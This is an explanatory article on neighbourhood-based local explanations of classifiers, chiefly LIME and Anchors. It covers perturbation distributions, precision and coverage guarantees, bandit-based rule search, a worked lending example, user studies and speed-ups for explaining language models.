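# Neighbourhood-based explanations and uncertainty about the input

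## What a local explanation claims, and three meanings of "neighbourhood"

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. Each input consists of features, such as a person's income or the words in a sentence. The instance is the input whose prediction somebody wants to understand. Many classifiers, especially neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output, and their owners often keep the details secret. Researchers then treat the model as a black box, submitting inputs and observing predictions without using its inner workings.

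A local explanation describes why a model gave one prediction, and it is valid at most near that instance. The hope is that a model with complicated behaviour overall behaves simply close to the instance, as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge and decide whether to believe the prediction. It is harder to tell whether the list also holds for the next patient.

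### LIME and its missing boundary

The same paper introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). More than 21,000 papers had cited LIME by January 2025, according to the survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025). LIME first divides the instance into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, table columns or patches of an image. It makes altered copies by switching random parts off, then queries the black box on each copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, normally using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ is the kernel width, which the user chooses. It then fits a surrogate model, usually a linear one with few features, to match the black box's outputs on the weighted copies as closely as possible, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

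That weight never reaches zero. It is about 0.37 at a distance of σ, 0.02 at 2σ and 0.0001 at 3σ, so a reader who receives only the coefficients cannot tell how far they apply. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who invented LIME, wrote in *Nothing Else Matters* that even if an explanation is faithful locally, it is not easy to know what the local region is. To compare LIME with an early version of Anchors, their later method based on if-then rules, they had to define the region themselves. They counted a LIME explanation as covering every instance within some distance of the original, and tried a range of distances.

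The gap can mislead people in ordinary cases. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, give the example of a model that judges whether a film review is positive. In LIME's explanation for a sentence containing "not bad", the word "not" pushes the prediction towards positive. This is correct for that sentence, but a reader who applies it to a sentence containing "not good" will guess wrong, and the explanation contains no warning against doing so.

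*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region R that contains the instance, paired with a simple classifier g that should match the black box inside R. The local loss is the probability that g and the black box disagree on an input from R, and the local mass is the probability that an input falls in R. A low loss means little without the mass, because shrinking R to the instance alone can bring the loss to zero. If R is the whole input space, g replaces the model. On numerical data, Anchors returns a box for R, with the same prediction throughout. LIME leaves R implicit at best, as something like a ball of unstated radius.

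### A lending example

Suppose a lender's model approves an application when income minus debt is at least 30, with all amounts in thousands. Income is uniform from 0 to 100, and debt is independent of income and uniform from 0 to 50. The model approves an applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 20. An explanation method that treats the model as a black box has no access to the rule, so it can only submit pairs of income and debt and record the decisions.

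### Three things called a neighbourhood

Papers on local explanation use "neighbourhood" for at least three different things.

The perturbation distribution is the probability distribution a method draws its altered copies from. For the lender, it could be the two uniform distributions just given. Designers can choose it quite freely. On images, LIME greys out patches, while Anchors keeps some patches and pastes a different photograph over the rest. On text, Anchors swaps words for similar words of the same grammatical type. The copies don't have to be close to the instance. LIME deliberately samples both near and far, and *Green LIME* (2025) notes that many samples are so far away that their weight is barely above zero.

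The explanation region is the set of inputs to which the explanation is claimed to apply. If the explanation of the loan decision is a rule that begins "if income is at least 60", its region includes everyone who meets that condition, even an applicant with an income of 100 and a debt of 50, who hardly resembles the original applicant.

The uncertainty region is the set of values that the true input might have, given what somebody measured or reported. It does not depend on the explanation method. If the application form rounds income to the nearest ten, a reported 70 means anything from 65 to 75. Missing values also produce regions, often large ones. Béjar, Morgado and colleagues (2023), in *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs*, treat an incomplete input as the set of all inputs that fill in the blanks, and ask which predictions remain possible. One of their examples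 is a decision tree that diagnoses dengue fever from five blood measurements and body temperature. For a patient with no temperature reading and no neutrophil count (a type of white blood cell), the tree could predict either "likely" or "very likely". When a temperature of 36.3 degrees is added, only "likely" remains possible, although the neutrophil count is still missing.

Any one of these can change while the other two stay the same. Suppose the lender's analyst stops drawing incomes uniformly and draws them from past applications. The rule "income is at least 60" still covers the same people, and the applicant's income is no more or less certain, but the share of covered people whom the model refuses may change. If the analyst instead keeps the uniform draws and adds a condition on debt, only the explanation region changes, becoming smaller. Ribeiro and colleagues note that LIME and Anchors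 can similarly use the same perturbation distribution, yet an anchor has a definite boundary, and its extent adapts to the model's behaviour.

If the sampling and the rule stay the same but the income figure may be wrong by up to 15, the true income could be 55, and the rule might not apply to this applicant. The rule could then describe the model accurately and still be the wrong explanation for this person.

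LIME has no stated explanation region, so it is hard to separate the region from the perturbation distribution. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, built artificial data with eight features, of which a known set of three mattered in each part of the input space. At its default sampling width, LIME mostly picked out features that divide the space into parts. When they cut the width to a tenth for one data point, LIME recovered much of the signal from the three features that matter locally. The model and the instance were the same both times. Either explanation could be useful, but they answer different questions, and users have little to guide their choice between them. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, describe both the sampling distribution and the definition of locality as heuristic choices, and the kernel width as especially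 hard to set when there are many features.

LIME's random alterations represent measurement error only if someone has chosen their distribution to fit the actual errors, even though both involve values close to the recorded ones. Deleting words from a review, for example, does not imitate any mistake a reviewer is likely to make.

### What more queries can and cannot fix

Explanations can be uncertain for several reasons, and the remedies differ. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer, 2025) treats an explanation as a function of the input, the explanation method's parameters (including random draws) and the model's weights. An error in any of these can change the explanation. For small input errors, the effect is roughly linear. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the input errors, the covariance of the explanation is approximately JΣJᵀ, where the matrix J contains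 the rate at which each part of the explanation changes with each feature.

Uncertainty about the input comes from sources such as rounding, faulty instruments and missing answers, and better measurement reduces it. A million queries to the lender's model would locate the line between approval and refusal very precisely without helping to establish whether the applicant really earns 70.

Sampling uncertainty arises because a method uses only finitely many altered copies, and another random batch would give a somewhat different answer. More queries reduce this part of the uncertainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, about 740 random queries are enough to estimate a proportion to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whatever the model is. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 18,400, because halving the error requires four times as many queries.

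Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, show the effect of too few queries. They added error bars to LIME's coefficients and explained one prediction on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. With 100 altered copies, the error bars overlapped, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. With 2,000 copies, the bars were narrower and "female" clearly mattered most. They also proved that, as the number of copies grows without limit, the uncertainty in the coefficients goes to zero but the linear surrogate's misfit does not. More copies cannot make a linear surrogate match a black box that curves near the instance.

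The model's own uncertainty is different again. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) lists five sources of uncertainty in a classifier's prediction. Measurement error in the new input is only one. The others are errors in the training data, the choice of model, the estimates of its parameters, and the possibility that the available features do not determine the class. For example, one borrower may repay and another default even though their incomes and debts are identical. Querying the finished model more often cannot reduce this last kind of uncertainty, because the model gives both borrowers the same answer every time.

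LIME takes the model's prediction as given. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, warns that explaining a prediction about which the model is highly uncertain may create false confidence. Error bars like those of Slack and colleagues do not remove this danger, because narrow bars around a coefficient mean that the method has estimated the surrogate precisely, and the model can still be badly wrong about the borrower.

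The sources are easy to confuse in experiments as well. One might test how sensitive an explanation is to measurement error by adding a little noise to the input and seeing how much the explanation changes. Chiaburu and colleagues observed that LIME's explanations keep changing even as the added noise shrinks towards zero, because the method's random sampling also causes variation. Anyone running this test on LIME should first run LIME several times on the unchanged input to measure that variation.

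### No exceptions, or few exceptions

Some methods provide one of two kinds of guarantee with their explanations. A worst-case guarantee means that every input in the explanation region receives the same prediction. A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions but limits how often they occur under a stated distribution.

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, set the two definitions side by side. Let x be the instance, f the model and S a set of features. In the worst-case version, f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that agrees with x on S. This is the condition behind abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. In the probabilistic version,

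Pr[ f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ] ≥ δ,

where z comes from a chosen distribution and δ is a threshold such as 0.95. Anchors uses a condition of this kind. Setting δ to 1 gives back the worst-case version, provided the distribution leaves out no possible input.

An explanation that guarantees the model's answer can be far larger than one that makes the answer nearly certain. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a model with 1,000 yes/no features. The first feature is worth 1,000 points, each of the others is worth one point, and the model answers "yes" at 1,250 points or more. The instance has every feature switched on. To guarantee the answer in the worst case, an explanation must fix 251 features: the first and any 250 others. But if the features outside the explanation are random, each on or off with equal probability, fixing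 the first feature alone gives a "yes" with probability above 0.999999, since about 500 of the other 999 will be on and only 250 have to be.

One feature is far easier to read than 251, but the short explanation depends heavily on the coin-flip assumption. If each of the other features were on only a fifth of the time, about 200 of them would be on in a typical input, and the model would almost always answer "no". The one-feature explanation would be nearly useless, while the 251-feature one would still hold. A probabilistic guarantee therefore means little unless the reader knows the distribution.

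Another drawback of probabilistic explanations is that fixing an extra feature can lower the probability that the prediction holds, though it can never break a worst-case guarantee. In a smaller, five-feature model from the same paper, fixing the first feature preserves the prediction for half of all random completions. Fixing the second as well lowers the share to three eighths, because that feature's value in the instance counts against the prediction.

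Research on robustness, a model's ability to keep its prediction when the input changes slightly, has the same division. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which requires every input within a fixed distance to receive the same prediction, from probabilistic robustness, which is the probability that the prediction stays the same after a random change. The adversarial standard makes sense if an opponent may search for exceptions, but it may be stricter than necessary for accidental noise. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who asks why the bank refused her a loan and receives a short profile for which 95% of applicants are also refused. They expect that she would not much care whether the true figure was 95% or 94.9997%, and would prefer the shorter explanation.

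The two forms of guarantee also require different access to the model. Random queries can support a probabilistic guarantee for any black box. They can refute a worst-case guarantee by finding an exception, but they cannot establish one over a large region. If exceptions make up one millionth of the region, for example, a thousand random queries will miss them all 99.9% of the time. Ruling out exceptions requires either checking every possible input in the region or reasoning about the model's internal workings.

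## How Anchors finds a rule and what its guarantee says

Anchors explains a model's prediction with an if-then rule, called an anchor, whose conditions are true of the instance and almost determine the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one model to predict which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly. One of its anchors is "if the FICO score is at most 649, predict a bad loan". When this American credit score is that low, the loan amount and other details rarely change the prediction. Another of their models predicts whether people released from prison will be rearrested. One of its anchors includes the conditions "male" and "black", and they concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions.

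### Precision, coverage and two kinds of failure

Let f be the black box, x the instance and D the perturbation distribution. A rule A is a set of conditions that all hold for x. Two numbers describe it:

precision(A) = Pr[ f(z) = f(x) ], for z drawn from D among the inputs that satisfy A

coverage(A) = Pr[ z satisfies A ], for z drawn from D

The user chooses a threshold τ, and ideally the method would accept a rule only if its precision is at least τ. For an arbitrary black box nobody can compute the precision exactly, so the method has to estimate it from samples. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for a little less, namely that the precision reaches τ with high probability. Many rules may meet that requirement, and they prefer the one that applies most widely. The full problem is:

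maximise coverage(A), subject to P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

If τ is 0.95, up to one in twenty of the inputs that satisfy the rule may receive a different prediction. A given rule's precision is fixed, and δ is the chance that an unlucky batch of samples leads the method to accept a rule whose precision is below τ. Coverage has no such guarantee. The method only estimates it, and the search may miss the rule with the highest coverage.

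In the lending example, we know that the lender approves applicants when income minus debt is at least 30, so we can work out both numbers by hand. The applicant here has an income of 70 and a debt of 20, both known exactly. The model approves everyone with an income of 80 or more, because no debt exceeds 50. Between incomes of 60 and 80, the approved share rises steadily from 60% to 100% and averages 80%. Half the people with an income of at least 60 are in that band, so "income ≥ 60" has a precision of 0.90. The same reasoning gives the other rows.

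| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| income ≥ 60 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| income ≥ 70 | 0.967 | 0.30 |
| income ≥ 70 and debt ≤ 40 | 1.00 | 0.24 |

With τ at 0.95, "income ≥ 60" fails. Both other rules pass, and "income ≥ 70" has higher coverage than the longer rule. The model still refuses about one in thirty of the people "income ≥ 70" covers. For example, an applicant with an income of 72 and a debt of 48 satisfies the rule, but the model refuses the loan because income exceeds debt by only 24.

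### What a run of matching samples certifies

Suppose an analyst picks one rule in advance, draws 59 random inputs that satisfy it, and finds that the model gives all 59 the same prediction as the instance. If the rule's precision were below 0.95, the chance of getting 59 matching predictions would be less than 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.0485. So 59 matches, but not 58, are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the rule's precision is at least 0.95.

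Good rules often fail this test. "Income ≥ 70" has a precision of 0.967, but it would produce 59 matches in a row only about one time in seven. To certify it, the analyst has to allow for some mismatches and draw about 900 samples if mismatches turn up at the expected rate. Rules further above the threshold need fewer samples, and one with a precision of 0.99 would need only about 120.

The calculation also depends on the analyst choosing the rule before seeing any samples. Suppose there are 100 candidate rules, each with a precision of 0.93, so none should pass. Each has a 1.4% chance of matching 59 times in a row, and if the samples are independent, the chance that at least one does so is about 75%. Someone who tests all 100 and keeps the one with the best result will usually certify a rule that should have failed.

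The simplest remedy is to divide δ by the number of rules tested. The required run then grows from 59 to 149 matches for 100 rules, and to about 330 for the million or so rules possible with twenty conditions. The increase per rule is modest, but sampling a million rules a few hundred times each takes hundreds of millions of queries to the model.

### Growing a rule one condition at a time

Anchors avoids most of those queries by building rules from the bottom up. It starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input. In each round it forms candidates by adding one condition that is true of the instance to the current rule, and looks for the candidate with the highest precision. If that candidate qualifies as an anchor, the search can stop. Otherwise another round begins. For data in tables, Ribeiro and colleagues make each sample by keeping the conditions in the rule and taking the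 remaining values together from one row of a validation dataset.

Finding the best candidate rule with few queries is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates and can learn about a machine only by playing it. In Anchors, each candidate rule is a machine. To play it, the method draws one input that satisfies the rule and queries the model. The reward is 1 if the prediction matches the one for the instance being explained and 0 if it doesn't, so the long-run average reward is the rule's precision. The goal is to identify the best rule quickly, regardless of the rewards collected along the way.

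Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It keeps an upper and a lower bound on the precision of each candidate. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) sets out the bounds exactly. If a share p of a candidate's N samples matched, the bounds are the largest and smallest values of q for which

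N × kl(p, q) ≤ β, where kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The function kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly a true rate of q fits an observed rate of p. The bounds enclose every precision whose misfit to the samples is within a limit set by β. In KL-LUCB, β is ln(k n t^γ / δ), where n is the number of candidates, t is the number of samples so far, and k and γ are constants. The intervals therefore widen to allow for more candidates and for repeated looks at the data.

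For a single rule fixed in advance, β can be as small as ln(1/δ), or about 3 when δ is 0.05. If 95 of 100 samples match, the bounds are then about 0.88 and 0.99. Hoeffding's inequality would give a lower bound of 0.83. The KL bounds are tighter because they account for the smaller random variation in rates near 1, and anchors have precisions near 1. When all N samples match, the lower bound is δ^(1/N). At N = 59 that is just over 0.95, as in the previous calculation.

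At each step, KL-LUCB selects the candidate with the highest observed precision and, from the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It draws a new sample for each and updates their bounds. It stops once the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by at most a tolerance ε. Most queries therefore go to the candidates that are close to the best, and a candidate that matches only half the time soon stops being sampled. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared this approach with "racing", which samples all the surviving candidates equally and eliminates the weak ones, and found strong evidence in favour of adaptive sampling.

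With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen candidate's precision is within ε of the best candidate's. This guarantee is fairly loose if ε is 0.1. "Income ≥ 60" and "income ≥ 70" differ in precision by less than 0.07, so KL-LUCB could pick either and still satisfy it. Whether to accept the chosen candidate as an anchor is a separate decision. To make it, the method keeps sampling the rule until the lower bound on its precision is above τ or the upper bound is below τ.

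### Why the search keeps several rules

A search that keeps only one rule at a time can't undo a bad choice. It also doesn't take coverage into account directly, and relies on short rules applying widely. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use a beam search, which keeps the B best candidates of each length and extends all of them. A version of KL-LUCB picks these B best arms instead of a single one. When a candidate passes the precision test, it replaces the best anchor so far if its coverage is higher. The search drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than the best anchor's, because adding conditions can't increase a rule's coverage.

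The lending example shows the difference. Suppose each available condition is either "income at least" or "debt at most" a multiple of ten. Ten of these conditions are true of the applicant and exclude at least one person. If its estimates are accurate, the one-rule search picks "income ≥ 70", which has the highest precision, and stops because it meets the precision threshold. A beam of ten keeps all ten conditions for the next round, including "income ≥ 60" and "debt ≤ 40", which have precisions of only 0.90 and 0.50 respectively. Together these two make a rule with a precision of 0.969 and a coverage of 0.32, which is slightly more coverage than "income ≥ 70" has, even though the rule is longer.

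Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95, B to 10, ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05. They did not test how much the results depend on these settings. Each explanation in their paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes. The search always ends because, in the worst case, it can return a valid but nearly useless rule that fixes every feature at the instance's value.

### A weaker test in the software

People who use Anchors may get a different guarantee from the one in the paper. The implementation in Alibi, an open-source library from the software company Seldon, accepts a rule if its observed precision is at least τ and its lower bound is above τ − 0.05. With τ at 0.95, a rule that matches on 190 of 200 samples can pass, although its lower bound is only about 0.90. A rule with a true precision of 0.93 would do at least that well about one time in six. Setting the 0.05 margin to zero would restore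 the paper's condition but require many more queries for rules near the threshold.

The code also adjusts δ for the number of candidates under test, dividing it by 1 + (B − 1) × the number of features. Seldon's *anchor base*, the reference page for this code, gives a default beam width B of 1. The divisor is then 1, so δ is unchanged and the search again keeps one rule at a time. The samples used to select a rule also count towards its final test, so a lucky early run can help the rule both get selected and pass the test.

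Sorting numbers into ranges causes another problem. Alibi does this with features such as age or income, and its conditions refer to the ranges. Two people can fall into the same range on every feature and still receive different predictions, so even the longest possible rule may miss the precision threshold. Alibi then returns the failing rule with the highest coverage, according to its documentation. A user should therefore check the reported precision before treating the output as an anchor. Alibi can also return an empty rule with a coverage of 1. This means the prediction hardly ever changes under the perturbations, which is common when one class is much more frequent than the others.

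### What a 95% rule leaves open

Even a correctly certified anchor guarantees only an average over the rule's region, so the reader can't be certain about any other particular input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turned this observation into a theorem in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They ask what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. An explanation counts as informative if, for some random samples of inputs, it rules out at least one pattern of predictions that was possible before.

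If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, anchors with a precision below 1 are uninformative in this sense. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each of a handful of inputs and give each box any label. The boxes can be so small that the rule's precision barely changes, and small changes elsewhere can restore it to exactly the reported value. A tree of limited depth can't make all these cuts, so if the reader knows that the depth is limited, the anchor does rule something out.

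This standard is demanding because it counts only what the reader can exclude for certain. A reader who accepts probabilities still learns that about 95% of random inputs satisfying the rule get the same prediction. But the theorem means that an anchor supports firmer conclusions about a simple model than about a complicated one, even when the rule and its precision are the same.

### Simulated users

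Ribeiro and colleagues judged explanations by whether they help people predict what the model will do on new cases. They first tested this with simulated users on three datasets, about income, rearrest and lending. For each dataset they trained a logistic regression, 400 boosted trees and a small neural network. The simulated user took the explanation of one instance and applied it to the test set. An anchor can be applied mechanically because its rule either covers a case or doesn't, but for LIME they had to assume something about how people behave.

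A naive LIME user, who applied the linear formula to every test case, was right between 66% and 81% of the time, depending on the dataset and model. The anchor user was right between 93.4% and 99.7% of the time. Two of the nine anchor averages were slightly below the 95% threshold. The guarantee applies to the perturbation distribution, which came from validation data, and new test cases may not match that distribution exactly.

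They then simulated a more careful LIME user, who made a prediction only when the linear formula gave a high enough probability. They tuned the cut-off on the test set so that this user was exactly as precise as the anchor user, which no real person could do. At that precision, LIME explanations covered more cases than anchors did for five models and fewer for four. On the income data, LIME covered 17% to 22% of cases and anchors covered 8% to 11%. On the lending data, LIME covered 5% to 12% and anchors covered 17% to 29%.

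A single anchor often explains very little of a model. For the boosted trees on the rearrest data, the average anchor applied to 4.8% of test cases. When anchors were chosen as a set, using a procedure that favours rules covering cases the others miss, ten of them covered about half of the test set.

### The study with 26 people

The participants were 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. For the income and rearrest datasets, each participant first browsed ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, and later a second. Before the explanations and after each one, they predicted the model's output on ten random test cases. They could answer "I don't know" and were instructed to make a prediction only if they were very confident. Everyone used LIME for one dataset and anchors for the other. They did a similar exercise with a model that answers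 questions about a picture, using two pictures and twenty questions before and after the explanation.

The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct and the percentage of cases that people chose to answer. Ribeiro and colleagues call the second percentage perceived coverage, because it reflects where people thought the explanation applied.

| Task and explanations seen | Correct, LIME | Correct, anchors | Answered, LIME | Answered, anchors |
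|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3 | 100.0 | 89.2 | 43.1 |
| Income, two | 89.9 | 87.4 | 78.5 | 62.3 |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1 | 97.8 | 55.4 | 24.6 |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9 | 95.8 | 63.1 | 45.4 |
| First picture, one | 57.5 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 31.9 |
| Second picture, one | 76.3 | 98.9 | 54.2 | 27.3 |

Anchors gave much higher precision in four of the six comparisons. LIME was very slightly ahead on the rearrest data after one explanation, and by 2.5 points on the income data after two. On the first picture, people who had seen no explanation were right 61.5% of the time, and LIME users did worse. People were faster with anchors throughout, taking 4 to 19 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 38 seconds with LIME.

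But people with anchors answered far fewer questions, which precision doesn't reflect. Multiplying precision by the share of questions answered gives a rough share of all cases that people predicted correctly. For the rearrest data after one explanation, this is 54% with LIME and 24% with anchors. LIME users got more cases right in all six comparisons, but in most of them they also got many more wrong. On the first picture, wrong predictions made up about 30% of all cases with LIME and 2% with anchors. So the main benefit of anchors in this study was that people knew when to say "I don't know". This is more valuable when a wrong guess about the model has serious consequences than when a person has to form some expectation about every case.

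The study was also small, with 26 participants. If they split evenly, 13 saw anchors for the rearrest data. Each answered a quarter of their ten questions there, so the 97.8% comes from about 32 answers. With so few answers, the gap between 97.8% and 98.1% is too small to be meaningful, but the 35-point gap on the first picture is harder to attribute to chance. In a poll afterwards, 21 participants preferred anchors, and 24 thought they would be more precise with them. The two who expected to be more precise with LIME had been more precise with anchors. All the participants were machine learning students, and loan applicants or doctors might use the rules differently.

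### Long rules and conflicting rules

Ribeiro and colleagues describe one weakness of their method that appears near a decision boundary. Almost any change to the instance there can change the prediction, so only a very specific rule is precise enough. In their example, the model gives a married blue-collar worker a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000 a year, and the anchor needs nine of the twelve features, including country, race, age range and education. A reader learns little from this anchor except that the case is close to the boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases, although people may still apply it too widely.

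Anchors for different predictions can also apply to the same input. In the lending example, an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 47 is refused, and "income below 75 and debt at least 45" is an anchor for that refusal, with a precision of 1. The applicant with an income of 72 and a debt of 48 satisfies both this rule and "income ≥ 70", an anchor for approval. Someone with both rules wouldn't know which prediction to expect for this applicant.

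Ribeiro and colleagues thought such conflicts unlikely, because anchors are precise and because their procedure for choosing a set of anchors favours rules with little overlap. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reran the original experiments and found conflicting anchors in every use case. They count two rules as conflicting if the rules predict different classes and some permissible input satisfies both. An input is permissible if it obeys background constraints, for example that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000. A logic solver can determine whether a permissible input satisfies both rules without drawing samples.

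The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because one possible input is enough to create a conflict under this definition. High precision limits the probability of an overlap, since each input in it is an exception to one rule or the other. If both rules have a precision of at least 0.95 under the same distribution, the overlap's probability is at most 5% of their combined coverage. In the lending example, the two rules overlap for only 0.5% of applicants. So conflicts can turn up in every dataset while affecting few inputs per pair, though they add up across hundreds of anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend alerting the user when two anchors conflict, and perhaps raising τ.

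### Testing anchors on held-out data

Anchors judges a rule by samples that it generates itself. Alkhatib, Boström and Johansson (2022), in *Assessing Explanation Quality by Venn Prediction*, proposed checking each finished rule against separate real cases. They collect the n cases in a calibration set that satisfy the rule and count the number k to which the black box gives a particular label. Their method, a form of Venn prediction, then gives an interval for how likely that label is under the rule:

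from k / (n + 1) to (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If a rule covers 99 calibration cases and the black box gives the rule's label to 95 of them, the rule's interval runs from 0.95 to 0.96. The width is always 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration cases the rule covers. A rule that covers only one case therefore has an interval 0.5 wide, and the check provides almost no information about that rule.

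They applied this to 12 datasets, with boosted trees as the black box and a precision threshold of 0.9. They compared it with association rule mining, which searches for conditions that frequently occur together with a label. The mining started from the conditions in the anchors, so the experiment mostly compares two ways of combining the same conditions.

Anchors did worse than the mined rules when every rule counted equally. On a bank marketing dataset, the average interval was 0.38 wide for anchors and 0.01 for the mined rules, which implies that many anchors covered hardly any calibration cases. When each rule was weighted by the number of cases it covers, the width for anchors fell to 0.002, and across the 12 datasets the difference in width was no longer significant. The mined rules still pointed more decisively to one class.

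The mined rules also left many cases unexplained, up to 40% in one dataset, while anchors covered practically every case. Alkhatib and colleagues used a score that averages the lower bounds for the black box's actual prediction and gives zero to cases without a rule, and anchors did significantly better on it. Without that penalty, and only on cases that both methods covered, anchors scored slightly lower than the mined rules. The anchors' average was below 0.9 on two datasets, customer churn (0.86) and internet advertisements (0.88). These averages include every anchor that applies to a case, even one that predicts the other class, so conflicts between anchors lower them. They show that a person who relies on whichever anchors happen to apply can get less than the advertised reliability, though they don't show directly that individual rules missed the threshold.

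### Speed, and anchors for language models

Each anchor can take thousands of queries, which matters little for a small model but makes a language model slow to explain. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) used Anchors to explain how the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024, classified film reviews as positive or negative. One explanation took 513 seconds on average, or about eight and a half minutes. If a commercial provider charged for each query, the explanation would also cost money.

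MAnchors speeds up the search by reusing rules from earlier searches. When Anchors explains an input, MAnchors stores the input along with a rule from partway through the search, with a precision of about 0.8. Such a rule is short and applies widely. For a new input, MAnchors looks up the most similar stored input. If the two are similar enough, it replaces each condition in the stored rule with the closest feature of the new input. For example, if the stored rule for a positive sentence required the word "best", the new rule might require "nice". The normal search then continues from this rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches τ. If no stored input is similar enough, MAnchors runs Anchors from the beginning and stores the result.

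For Llama 3, the average time fell from 513 to 59 seconds, a speedup of 8.7 times, with 87% fewer samples. The speedup was smaller for models that answer quickly. It was 1.8 to 2.1 times for three models of the income data, 1.9 times for an image classifier, and 1.7 times for a random forest on the film reviews. Yu and colleagues also tested the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, and found speedups of 4.6 times on a sentiment dataset and 2.9 times on sorting news articles by topic.

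The rules get slightly worse in exchange. For Llama 3, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09, and average length rose from 4.3 to 5.4 conditions. A poorly matched stored rule brings in conditions that the new input doesn't need, and the search has to add others to compensate. For Gemma 2 on the sentiment data, coverage fell by nearly a quarter, from 0.17 to 0.13, which is more than the modest change Yu and colleagues describe. They had tuned their settings to keep the average change in coverage below 10%.

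They also set δ unusually high, at 0.6, where the original paper used 0.05. Under their own definition of an anchor, that requires only 40% confidence that the precision reaches 0.95. A smaller δ would take more samples for both methods, so the times in these experiments may understate how long it takes to find a well-certified anchor. The language models also chose from a short list of labels in every test. Free text has no single label to compare, so someone would first have to decide which differences between two answers count as a changed prediction.

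## How the choice of sampled neighbours changes the explanation

An anchor's precision depends on the perturbation distribution used to measure it. If an analyst draws the altered copies differently, which rules pass the precision threshold can change, even though the model is the same.

The lending example has so far used debts that are independent of income, so an applicant with an income of 20 is as likely to owe 45 as one with an income of 90. With those debts, the best anchor for the applicant with an income of 70 and a debt of 20 was "income ≥ 60 and debt ≤ 40", with a coverage of 0.32. Suppose the analyst finds these debts unrealistic and instead draws each one uniformly between zero and half the applicant's income. The precision of the rule "income ≥ 50" then rises from 0.82 to 0.98, so it becomes an anchor, and it covers half of all applicants. The lender's model still subtracts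 debt from income, but the new rule has no condition on debt because the samples no longer include people with modest incomes and large debts.

### Tables

For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues copy the features outside the rule from a single real row, which keeps combinations such as age and education plausible. The copied values can still contradict the rule, for example when the rule requires "never married" and the other values come from a man recorded as a husband. Copying only from rows that already satisfy the rule avoids this, but very few rows may satisfy a long rule.

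Numerical features must first be divided into ranges. Alibi's documentation describes cutting them at quantiles, such as the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data. The cuts limit which rules are possible. With these three cuts and the original, independent debts, the lender's analyst can't use "income ≥ 60", because income is cut only at 25, 50 and 75. The best anchor is then "income ≥ 50 and debt ≤ 25", with a precision of 0.99 but a coverage of only 0.25. *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) mentions a variant of Anchors by Delaunay and colleagues that instead places the cuts where they separate the classes, using as few ranges as possible.

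Other explanation methods obtain neighbours for tabular data differently. In their survey, Knab and colleagues describe DLIME, which samples from the data points nearest to the instance, and LORE, which generates artificial neighbours with a genetic algorithm.

### Text

For text, Alibi can swap words for similar ones, as in the original Anchors paper. It can also replace words with the placeholder "UNK", for "unknown", or hide some words and use a language model such as BERT to generate replacements that fit the sentence.

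In the positive review "This is a good book", the placeholder removes "good" and adds nothing, so the model has to classify the review from the remaining words. Substituting a similar word might give "great", which would not change the prediction, or "bad", which occurs in much the same contexts and would probably reverse it. A language model might produce "new" or "long". Whether the anchor must include "good" therefore depends partly on the replacement scheme.

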